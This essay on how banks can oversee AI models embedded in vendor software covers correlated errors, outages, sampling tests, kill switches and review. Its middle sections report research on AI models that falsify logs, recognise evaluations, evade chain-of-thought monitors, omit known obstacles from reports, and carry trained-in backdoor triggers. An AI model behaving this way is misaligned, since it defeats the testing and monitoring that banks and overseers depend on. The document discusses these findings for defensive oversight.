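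Pairing one of the leading models with a small open-weight model lowered the correlation to 0.07. The small models made different mistakes from the leading models, but they picked the right answer only about 66 per cent of the time, so adding them does not solve the bank's problem. A vote of all 11 models was right on 91.5 per cent of pairs, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3 per cent on their own.

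Adding more models and taking a vote can even reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but correct models were sometimes outvoted because models that erred on a question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. Using copies of one model also adds little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

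Studies that infer shared weaknesses from models' agreement face a serious objection, because unrelated models will both fail on questions that are simply hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) accounted for the difficulty of each question and found that most of the excess agreement disappeared, with some of it turning slightly negative. They then showed that the result depends on which models the researcher includes. If all of them fail on the same question because they learned from the same data, the method labels the question as hard and hides the shared weakness. Their data could not show whether hard questions or shared weaknesses explained the agreement.

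The cause of a shared failure matters less to a bank than to researchers. If both tools fail on a rambling, badly spelled letter, the customer goes unanswered whether the cause is the letter or a flaw that both models share. The bank needs to know how often the checking tool catches what the complaints product missed. It can measure this by running the checking tool on letters that the product got wrong. A tool that catches 95 of 100 such letters is worth its price, but one that catches 50 may not be. An employee is probably a better check than either tool, as long as they read the letter before they see the summary.

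### One algorithm in many banks

Economists and computer scientists studied shared mistakes before today's models existed. They call the problem *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting one crop everywhere. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory in 2021. According to the summary in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they found that decision-makers can be collectively worse off when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it beats every alternative that each of them has. Each firm becomes more accurate by switching, but the firms now make the same errors. In hiring, for example, no firm is left to pick up a good applicant whom the shared algorithm undervalues.

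Later researchers proposed that the same thing happens when firms use different products with common parts, such as one foundation model or the same training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) calls this the component sharing hypothesis. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) applies a similar idea to banks. It defines *algorithmic coupling* as the extra correlation between two banks' AI-driven decisions that comes from shared models, data or vendors. If banks are coupled in this way, an attack that works against one bank's system would probably work against the others too. For embedded models, the definition matters most if a regulator applies it to the model providers, because two banks with no vendor in common may both use software that summarises complaints with Provider A's model.

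Raghavan helped to start this theory, but the later *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture does less harm than its critics suppose. If 90 firms each have one job and 100 people apply, ten people stay jobless whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A single algorithm is also easier to inspect for discrimination. Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that several different algorithms together hold more information than one of the same quality. They reply that a single system combining them all could do as well, but they doubt that this is practical.

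The argument about jobs depends on a fixed number of places, so it does not carry over to complaints. When an algorithm overlooks a good applicant, somebody else gets the job, but no other customer gains when a summary leaves out a disputed payment. If a thousand banks had the same flaw, there would be a thousand times as many unanswered complaints. Lending falls between the two. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if firms accept everyone above a fixed score, people have a better chance when the algorithms differ. Many lenders work roughly that way.

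### How customers have lost access

Model providers have outages for ordinary technical reasons. On June 10, 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API returned errors for many hours, so software that called OpenAI's models failed too. On October 20 that year, a fault in Amazon Web Services' Virginia region interrupted services at companies including Lloyds Bank and the AI search company Perplexity. A bank could have lost an AI feature that day even if the model provider's own systems were working.

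Outages at a model provider may already be visible in financial markets. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices were all correlated with ChatGPT outages. This suggests that many investors were using the same service at the same time, though the board still considers the evidence that AI makes markets move together thin.

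Governments can also cut off access to a model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so a vendor that lost its Anthropic model could have had trouble getting access to OpenAI's newest one. Using two American providers still leaves a vendor exposed to this risk, because the same government can restrict both.

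The withdrawal lasted 19 days. If the complaints vendor had used one of the two models for its summaries, about 12,700 complaints would have arrived without a summary during that time. The vendor needs 25 days to adapt its instructions to a replacement, so the original model would have been back before the new one was ready. But a five-line summary doesn't need the most advanced model, and a vendor using an older or cheaper one would not have been affected. A bank therefore has good reason to ask why a vendor wants the newest model for a simple task.

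A dispute between a model provider and another customer can also affect a bank, even if it has nothing to do with banking. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its limits on the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened defence contractors' use of its models, and Anthropic went to court. Few banks sell to the Pentagon, but some of their vendors do. A document-search company with a large defence contract might drop Claude from that work and then, to avoid maintaining two versions, from the product it sells to banks.

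### What a replacement can do

A second model from another provider is the most direct protection against an outage, but only the vendor can set it up. The vendor has to write instructions for the second model, test it on complaints and keep this work up to date. If it leaves the second model untouched for a year, it may discover during an outage that the model's name now refers to a different model. Sending a few hundred letters a month through the second model would show whether it still works. The bank would have to accept that another company will receive customers' letters under its own retention terms, so it should complete due diligence on that provider before the vendor needs the second model.

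Backup providers' capacity is easy to overlook. If all 20 products on Provider A switched to Provider B, the number of the bank's products on Provider B would rise from 12 to 32. Other banks' vendors would be switching at the same time, and Provider B might turn some vendors away. A vendor that has paid for reserved capacity has a fallback, but one with an ordinary account may have to wait.

An open-weight model on the vendor's own computers avoids that problem, since nobody can switch it off from outside. The Financial Stability Board expects such models to reduce dependence on particular providers. Running one requires hardware and staff. A small model may write worse summaries, but a bank could tolerate this for a week if employees knew about it. The model's origin may also raise questions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and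 Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators are questioning banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether they deploy technology from China. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish some of the strongest open-weight models. A bank should find out which model the vendor keeps in reserve before an examiner asks.

The simplest fallback for complaints is for employees to read the full letters, as they did before the update. If a summary saves four minutes a complaint, the bank needs about 63 extra hours of work a day, or eight more employees, to keep up without it. That is manageable if the bank still has those eight people, but a problem if it cut the team when the summaries arrived. Employees who joined later may also never have sorted complaints from the full letter. Switching the summaries off for one day each quarter would reveal both problems at little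 cost.

Staffing needs add up when many products stop together. If each of the 20 products on Provider A needed eight extra people, the bank would have to find 160 people on the same morning. Each product's continuity plan might look sound because its writer assumed that other departments would have staff to lend. A bank that wants to limit concentration should therefore base the limit on work, so that no single provider's failure stops more than the bank can do by hand or leave undone until the provider recovers. A cap such as "no more than half our products with one provider" is easier to report, but the bank doesn't choose the providers, and half of its products may be trivial.

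An exit plan deals with a permanent loss, for instance if Provider A closes or the vendor refuses to stop using it after a serious fault. The usual plan covers how the bank gets its data back from the vendor, how long the move takes and who might take over. For an embedded model, the plan should also list the model behind each alternative product, because the bank could spend months moving to another vendor and still depend on Provider A. It should keep an option that takes less work, in which the bank stays with the vendor and the vendor changes the model or removes the feature.

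| Problem | Second provider | Open-weight reserve | Manual process | Exit plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of a few hours | Works if the vendor has tested it and reserved capacity | Works if it is already running | Works, within the limits of staff | Too slow |
| Government order against one provider | Works, unless the order reaches both | Works, unless the order covers the model | Works for a few weeks, at a cost | Useful if the order lasts |
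| Provider closes or becomes unacceptable | Works | Works, with lower quality perhaps | Buys time | Needed |
| Two tools make the same mistakes | Helps little | Makes different mistakes, but more of them | Helps, if people read the originals | No help |

Anand and colleagues report that European supervisors are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The Consumer Bankers Association and its partners want American examiners to move in the same direction, giving more weight to whether a bank has "circuit breakers" and can keep working through a disruption, and less to how much paperwork it collected before buying. That is sensible for embedded models. A bank could not have predicted the June 12 order from a questionnaire, but it would have been able to deal with it if it had a switch to turn the feature off and eight people who can read letters.

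### Whether a few strong providers are safer

Some people would say that a bank should not try to reduce its reliance on the large providers at all, because they have more security staff, data centres and experience of failure than small rivals. The Financial Stability Board accepts that well-resourced providers can improve a bank's resilience, and it warns that too many providers make a bank's systems complex and hard to manage. Each additional provider could also leak customers' letters.

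A rough calculation shows why relying on one strong provider can be better than spreading products across several weaker ones. Suppose the strong provider is unavailable 0.2 per cent of the time, and each of four weaker ones 1 per cent of the time. A bank that puts all 40 of its products on the strong provider loses all of them for about 18 hours a year. A bank that puts ten products on each weaker provider loses each product for about 88 hours a year, but seldom more than ten at once. Spreading the products is better only if the bank could cope with losing ten at once but not 40.

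Research on errors partly supports the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used models to rank real résumés, and compared the hires with human ratings of the applicants. Firms did best when they all used the latest models, which were more accurate than a random mixture of models, although their mistakes were more alike. A bank that picked a worse model to handle complaints, just to differ from other banks, would probably serve its customers less well.

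The argument is much weaker for the financial system as a whole. If the strong provider serves 500 banks, its 18 hours of downtime affect all of them at once, when bank staff, vendors' support desks and the remaining providers are already busy. The sector can become too dependent even if each bank makes a sensible choice. A single bank can do little about that, so supervising critical providers falls to regulators, who need to know which model providers the vendors use. The Bank of England's AI Consortium, a forum with industry, is now working on concentration among model providers, according to a 2026 letter from the Bank.

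The fictional bank should leave the complaints product on Provider A if Provider A's model writes the best summaries, and focus on the products whose work it cannot do by hand. It should ask the vendors of those products for a tested second model. It should also stop counting a second tool built on a similar model as an independent check.

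## Whether a bank can oversee a model it did not choose

The fictional bank has decided to keep its complaints product on Provider A, whose model shortens 20,000 letters a month. The bank did not choose the model and cannot see inside it, but it has to answer for the results.

Paperwork alone is poor evidence that the bank is in control. A bank can hold an inventory entry, a signed notice clause and a clean audit report without knowing whether last Tuesday's summaries were complete. A more useful definition has four conditions. A bank meaningfully oversees an embedded model if it can:

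1. learn how the model behaves in the use the bank makes of it
2. notice when that behaviour changes
3. act on what it learns
4. say what it cannot learn

The third condition rules out a committee that reads a monthly report but has no authority to switch anything off. The fourth helps the bank decide which work to keep away from the product. If none of the employees who check summaries reads Vietnamese, the bank cannot learn how the product handles Vietnamese letters. A bank that knows this sends those letters to someone who reads the language, instead of assuming the product handles them well because no one has reported a problem.

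Model developers can explain only fragments of what happens inside a large model. If oversight also required a bank to understand why the model writes what it writes, as some people believe, nobody could oversee any foundation model, and the term would not distinguish careful banks from careless ones.

### The argument that oversight is impossible

A sceptic could argue that no bank can meet these conditions for a model inside purchased software:

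1. The bank cannot inspect the model.
2. The bank's tests cover a sliver of the inputs the model could receive.
3. The vendor's instructions and filters hide the model from the bank.
4. The bank has no power over the model provider.

The sceptic's four premises are largely true, but they don't show that the bank's oversight is only paperwork. They are mostly about the model, while the bank has to oversee what happens to its customers' complaints.

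If Provider A gave the bank the model's parameters, the bank could not tell from them whether a summary will leave out a disputed payment. People who have the parameters find that out by reading summaries, which the bank can also do. Even for conventional models, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) accepts that comparing a model with others may be more practical than evaluating its theory. The bank does lose something by not inspecting the model, because counting failures does not explain them. If it finds ten omissions in long letters, it has to guess that length is the cause and then test the guess.

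The accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the share of the whole it covers, which is why a pollster can question 1,000 people about an election with 100 million voters. A test of 300 letters can therefore be informative even though, as the sceptic rightly says, it covers almost none of the letters people could write. The bank only needs to know about the letters its customers actually send, and it has thousands of those. The sceptic's objection is stronger when past letters are a poor guide to the next one, as with rare kinds of complaint and letters written to fool the software.

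The bank uses the whole product, including the vendor's instructions, so it should test the whole product. Testing the model alone could mislead it. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* includes a test of whether the model falsifies a log, in which GPT-5 was deceptive 3.4 per cent of the time when its instructions stated a goal weakly and 21 per cent of the time when they stated it strongly. The vendor's wording could affect a summary just as much. Because the bank can't see that wording, faults are harder to trace. If omissions rise in March, the bank can't tell whether the vendor edited its instructions or Provider A changed the model, and it needs the vendor to find out.

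The bank cannot make Provider A fix a fault or delete a letter. But it can tell its employees to read the letters, keep certain cases out of the feature, or stop using it, and these decisions determine whether a bad summary harms a customer. The lack of power is decisive only when the bank cannot decline the feature, as may happen with an assistant that a core provider builds into its system. The bank then fails the third condition, and only a regulator is likely to have enough influence to change that.

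### What a clean test establishes

If employees compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with the original letters and find no omitted grievance, the product may still make mistakes, because a product with a low error rate would often pass the same test.

If the true rate of bad summaries is *p*, the chance that 300 in a row are good is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1 per cent, that is about 0.049, so the product would pass slightly less than one time in 20. A bank that sees no failures in 300 cases can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. For any test with no failures, dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately this upper limit.

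At 20,000 complaints a month, a rate of 1 per cent still means 200 bad summaries.

| Summaries checked, all good | True rate is probably below | Bad summaries a month at that rate | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 2,500 hours |

To show that the omission rate is below 1 in 10,000, the bank would need to read about 30,000 summaries without finding an omission, which would take one employee more than a year. If the employee found even one, the bank would need to read more. The vendor's test found two omissions in 400 summaries, a rate of 0.5 per cent, but by the same kind of calculation the true rate could be as high as 1.6 per cent, or more than 300 summaries with omissions a month.

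A bank can also build up evidence over time. If it checks 300 summaries a month and finds nothing wrong for a year, it has 3,600 clean cases, which put the ceiling at about 17 bad summaries a month. This works only while the product stays the same. If the vendor moves to a new model in July, the checks from the first six months apply to a product the bank no longer uses.

Averages can also hide a fault concentrated in one kind of letter. Suppose one letter in 100 mentions a disputed payment in passing. A random sample of 300 will contain about three such letters. Even if the product left the payment out of half of its summaries of these letters, the sample would show no omissions more than one time in five. The bank should therefore draw a separate sample of 300 letters that mention a disputed payment. If all 300 summaries are good, the ceiling is 1 per cent, or two of the 200 such letters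 that arrive each month. Checking this sample takes another 25 hours, but the bank learns far more about the risk to its legal deadlines than it would from 300 more ordinary letters.

### Models that recognise a test

The arithmetic depends on the model behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary work, which is no longer a safe assumption for the newest models. According to the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing that it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduces the highlights with comments in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks later versions will always recognize evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning.

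Other companies' models also show signs of recognising tests. Testers found such signs in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated assessment of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, especially in strange or unusual scenarios, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the need for more realistic scenarios urgent. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48 per cent of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test, which checks for misbehaviour, in 14 per cent. Apollo could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in its tests than it would elsewhere. OpenAI has acknowledged that such awareness has already influenced the results of tests of this kind.

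The researchers were mostly looking for dishonesty and other misbehaviour, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model also summarises more carefully when it suspects a test. But the bank can easily avoid the problem by checking finished work, choosing which summaries to review only after the model has written them. A provider cannot easily do the same, because it does not have the bank's letters and is often not allowed to read its customers' text. A model is more likely to suspect a test when the letters are invented, particularly if an employee has put five unlikely complaints in each.

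According to Mowshowitz, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. In the complaints product, such an obstacle might be a scanned page that the model could not read. A summary that doesn't mention the page looks the same as a summary of a shorter letter, so the bank should include some badly scanned letters in its samples.

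OpenAI warned in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI has never tested the model at the bank's complaints desk.

### Defects that ordinary letters will not reveal

A model can also have a defect that appears only in response to a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, deliberately trained models to write safe code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. The models still did this after safety training. Someone who could tamper with a model's training data might secretly try something similar.

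Random sampling will probably miss a rare trigger phrase. If the phrase appears in one letter in 100,000, a sample of 300 letters has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, and a sample of 30,000 has about a 26 per cent chance. The bank could search for the phrase directly only if it already knew what the phrase was.

Accidental faults are much more likely than sabotage to cause bad summaries. The bank should still list hidden triggers among the things it cannot find out about the model, and consider what harm a trigger could do. In the complaints product, the worst result is a wrong summary at the top of a case, which an employee who opens the letter can correct. A model that can send payments or delete records could do far more damage before anyone noticed.

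### What outside evaluators can see

If the bank cannot study the model, perhaps a specialist can study it for everyone. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models for severe risks, has come closer to this than most. Its work in 2026 shows that an outsider can learn a lot about a model, but that little of what it learns may reach the public.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes a section on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that section and concluded that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized, among other things, the sample size, questions and framing of a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a version of the report with five passages missing from the public one, and a private supplement with some internal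 monitoring results.

In November 2026, METR published an independent assessment of how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic by October. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it thought the material could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusion but can't check most of the reasons for it.

Redaction isn't always this heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise.

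A bank can take some comfort from a provider that lets outsiders check its arguments and publish unfavourable findings. But METR was studying whether AI could speed up its own development or escape its developers' control, so it had no reason to test whether the models summarise complaint letters well.

### Limiting what the product may do

The bank can directly control how it uses the product, and limiting that use is the cheapest control. Suppose the product leaves a grievance out of 1 per cent of summaries, or 200 a month. If employees close every case from the summary alone, up to 200 customers a month go without an answer. If they open the letter in nine cases out of ten, and reading it always reveals the omission, that number falls to 20 without any change to the model.

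For the complaints product, the bank might sensibly let the software display a summary but not close a case, choose its category or write to the customer. A plain keyword rule can add protection by sending any letter with words such as "unauthorised", "fraud" or "never made this payment" to an employee for a full reading, whatever the summary contains. If the rule catches one letter in ten, and each takes an extra four minutes, the bank spends about 133 hours a month on it. The rule will miss a customer who writes "I don't recognise this", but the bank can read the rule, correct it and be certain that it won't change unexpectedly.

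Limits on how the software is used weaken over time, for example when the vendor adds a button marked "close as resolved", or when a manager sets a target of 20 cases an hour that nobody can meet while reading letters. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, warns in its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) that rewarding speed without also rewarding good decisions makes excessive trust in AI part of the work. The bank should therefore check the hourly target as well as the software settings.

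### How many errors reviewers catch

Human review is the usual answer to doubts about AI, but people who see a machine's answer first tend to agree with it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. In April 2026 Wolters Kluwer asked US banking professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, and 34 per cent chose automation bias, more than any other option. The survey did not measure how many errors reviewers miss.

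Medicine has better evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20 per cent of the time, and the most experienced about 46 per cent. Complaint reviewers will probably do better, because a letter is easier to read than a mammogram. But they face the same danger, because reviewers cannot tell from a fluent summary that something is missing.

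Reviewers can reduce the effect by reading the letter and listing its grievances before opening the summary. This takes longer than skimming both side by side, and the bank's estimate of five minutes per letter should allow for it. The employee who handled the case shouldn't review it.

The bank can also test how many omissions its reviewers catch. It takes 50 letters with good summaries, deletes one grievance from each summary, and mixes them unmarked into the normal review pile. If the reviewers find 40 of the 50, they catch about 80 per cent of omissions. A clean sample of 300 then supports a ceiling of 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or 250 bad summaries a month. If they find only 25, the ceiling is 2 per cent, or 400 a month. A bank that has never run this test doesn't know what ceiling its clean samples support. The test should use copies, so that no altered summary reaches a real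 case.

### Logs

A useful log combines the vendor's records of the model, version and instructions behind each summary with the bank's records of the summary as the employee saw it, whether the employee opened the letter, and what happened to the case. Together, these records show which customers a fault may have affected.

Suppose the vendor reports that summaries were faulty for three days in March but no longer has the dates. The bank would have to reread all 20,000 letters from that month, which would take nearly 1,700 hours. With the dates, it would reread about 2,000 letters in under 170 hours. If the bank's own log also shows that employees opened most of those letters, it can start with the few hundred that nobody opened.

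The bank can also use the log to check whether its limits work. If employees must open the letter before closing a case, and the log shows that many letters stay open for only three seconds, employees are clicking past them. The bank has to tell staff that it keeps these records, and it should use them to fix the workload before it uses them to discipline anyone.

### The switch, and the 72 per cent

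A bank that finds a serious fault needs to be able to turn the feature off. A June 2026 headline in the trade newspaper American Banker, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026), suggested that most banks could not. The article took the figure from the Wolters Kluwer survey and reported its two parts correctly, but the headline goes further than the survey supports.

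Wolters Kluwer asked 230 banking professionals which one of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. Regulatory reporting of AI failures was chosen by 87 people (37.83 per cent) and kill-switch protocols by 79 (34.35 per cent), which together make up the widely quoted 72 per cent. The remaining 28 per cent chose customer remediation or preparedness for adversarial attacks.

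The question was about relative weakness, so the 34 per cent is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of banks that lack a switch. A bank with an excellent switch would be counted if its other arrangements were even better, and a bank with no switch would be left out if its reporting was worse. Any two of the four options would total 50 per cent even if everybody chose at random. The respondents are also individuals, several of whom could work at the same bank, and the question covers all of a bank's AI, including models it built itself.

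Wolters Kluwer (2026) caused part of the confusion when it announced the results on May 28. It described the 34 per cent as respondents who said that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", but the question had not asked that. Corporate Compliance Insights later reported the answers correctly, as the two areas in which respondents felt least prepared. Grant Thornton (2026) surveyed 950 executives and found banks more likely than any other industry to say that their AI controls were untested. This finding is closer to the real worry, though Grant Thornton sells advice on controls and so has a reason to publicise it.

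Timing banks as they turn a feature off would give a useful figure. For an embedded model, the time depends heavily on who can turn it off. According to the inventory entry for the complaints product, only the vendor can turn off the summaries, so a fault on a Friday evening might last until Monday. A setting that the bank's administrator controls is better, and the bank should ask for one when it next negotiates with the vendor.

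Somebody must also have the authority to stop the feature. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that a bank has to settle this before an incident, because a model can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone sees the pattern. A rule fixed in advance helps an employee who fears that stopping the feature will annoy the head of complaints. For example, the bank might turn the summaries off if a monthly review of 300 finds five or more omissions. If the true omission rate were 0.5 per cent, chance alone would trigger this rule about once in 50 months. A rate of 3 per cent would trigger it in about 19 months out of 20. A rate of 2 per cent would trigger it only about seven times in ten, so the bank would have to wait another month or read more letters.

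The switch is useful only after someone notices the fault. In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Meghji describes the worst case as a model that drifts and makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months, which he calls a failure of monitoring. This is the more likely failure for complaint summaries too, and the monthly sample is what would catch it.

### Whether watching outcomes is enough

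In their May 2026 report, the Consumer Bankers Association and its partners come closest to arguing that a bank should concentrate on results. They think banks can no longer expect to know everything about a product before they use it, because vendors change their AI models continuously and may be unable to explain them even when acting in good faith. They would therefore judge a bank more by its "circuit breakers" than by its paperwork. They borrow here from the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande, who judges complex systems by how well they catch and contain failures that nobody can fully prevent.

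This approach suits the complaints product because the bank has the letters, and each letter contains the correct answer. An employee can check the product's output against the letters at any time, without Provider A's cooperation. The trade groups acknowledge that tools for real-time monitoring are still at an early stage, but the bank needs only a random sample and people to read it.

Monitoring outcomes is much less useful when the bank cannot see some of them. Suppose a purchased product uses a foundation model to screen loan applications, and the bank rejects the people it ranks lowest. The bank will learn which accepted borrowers failed to repay, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, so its records will omit the errors that hurt customers most. Monitoring also finds errors only after they happen. If a summary on Tuesday causes a customer to miss a legal deadline, a review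 on Thursday is too late to prevent the harm, even if the bank can compensate her.

### Whether the bank needs access to the provider

People who think oversight needs access to the provider are right that the bank cannot learn some facts by sampling, because only Provider A has them. Even if the bank read every summary the product has ever written, it would not learn how long Provider A keeps the letters, whether its servers mishandled some requests last week, or what its tests revealed about the next version.

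The trade groups, which oppose direct supervision of subcontractors by banks, partly agree. They encourage regulators to look at model risk when they examine service providers, and note that only a handful of cloud companies and model developers matter here. But they also say that the agencies have too few examiners and may not have authority over every such company, and that bank examiners would find a large technology company hard to examine. So they want the agencies to study using the Bank Service Company Act rather than rely on it immediately.

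METR's experience supports giving experts access to a provider's private evidence. With that evidence, METR was able to identify a weak argument in a provider's risk report, which an ordinary customer would have struggled to do. But a small bank would not know how to use the same evidence, and a provider that fears leaks to competitors is unlikely to send it to 4,000 banks. Access should go to a regulator or an independent evaluator, who could then publish the few facts that every customer needs, such as confirmed retention periods and the dates of faults.

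Until that happens, a bank has to decide whether it can accept not having those facts. It can judge the quality of the summaries without them by checking a sample, but it cannot check the storage of the letters that way. If the vendor's word and the provider's published terms on storage do not satisfy the bank, it can still keep the most sensitive letters out of the feature.

### Uses a bank should refuse

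Some jobs are a poor fit for a model that the bank cannot test well enough, however good the vendor. Suppose a bank's software freezes the accounts of customers it suspects of fraud. A wrong freeze can keep someone from receiving wages or paying rent, so the bank wants an error rate below 1 in 10,000. To show that the software meets this target, the bank would need about 30,000 freeze decisions without an error, which would take 60 years at 500 decisions a year. Monitoring can't provide the assurance that the bank wants, so an employee has to make each decision, or the bank has to do without the feature.

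| Use of a purchased product | Can the bank see the errors? | Cases a year | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests titles for internal slides | Yes, at a glance | Any number | Allow, with no sampling |
| Summarises complaints; an employee opens each letter | Yes, by comparing it with the letter | 240,000 | Allow, with monthly samples |
| Closes minor complaints by itself | Yes, but only after the customer has had no answer | Perhaps 100,000 | Refuse for now |
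| Ranks loan applicants | Only for those the bank accepts | 10,000 | Refuse as the sole basis for rejection |
| Freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud | Yes, usually when the customer calls | 500 | Refuse without a human decision |

The best objection to refusing the software is that banks have never held their employees to this standard. No bank tests a new complaints clerk on 30,000 letters. If clerks who read full letters miss 2 per cent of grievances and a product misses 1 per cent, refusing the product would mean missing more grievances. The objection is sound for complaints, and the bank should measure its clerks' error rate on the same sample of letters before it judges the software.

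The comparison between a model and a clerk is less convincing for account freezes. A clerk who freezes the wrong account can explain why, and a colleague will probably not make the same mistake at the same time. A model that misreads one kind of transaction may misread it for every customer who has one, and may start doing so suddenly after an unannounced update. This difference justifies a stricter standard for the software than for the clerk when a decision is hard to reverse.

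Small banks that refuse may also lose customers to rivals that answer in seconds. It is better to refuse particular uses than whole products. The fictional bank can keep the summaries and decline to use the button that closes cases.

A bank should write down which uses it will refuse before a vendor offers them. Otherwise, an employee with 80 open cases will use a "close as resolved" button the day it appears.
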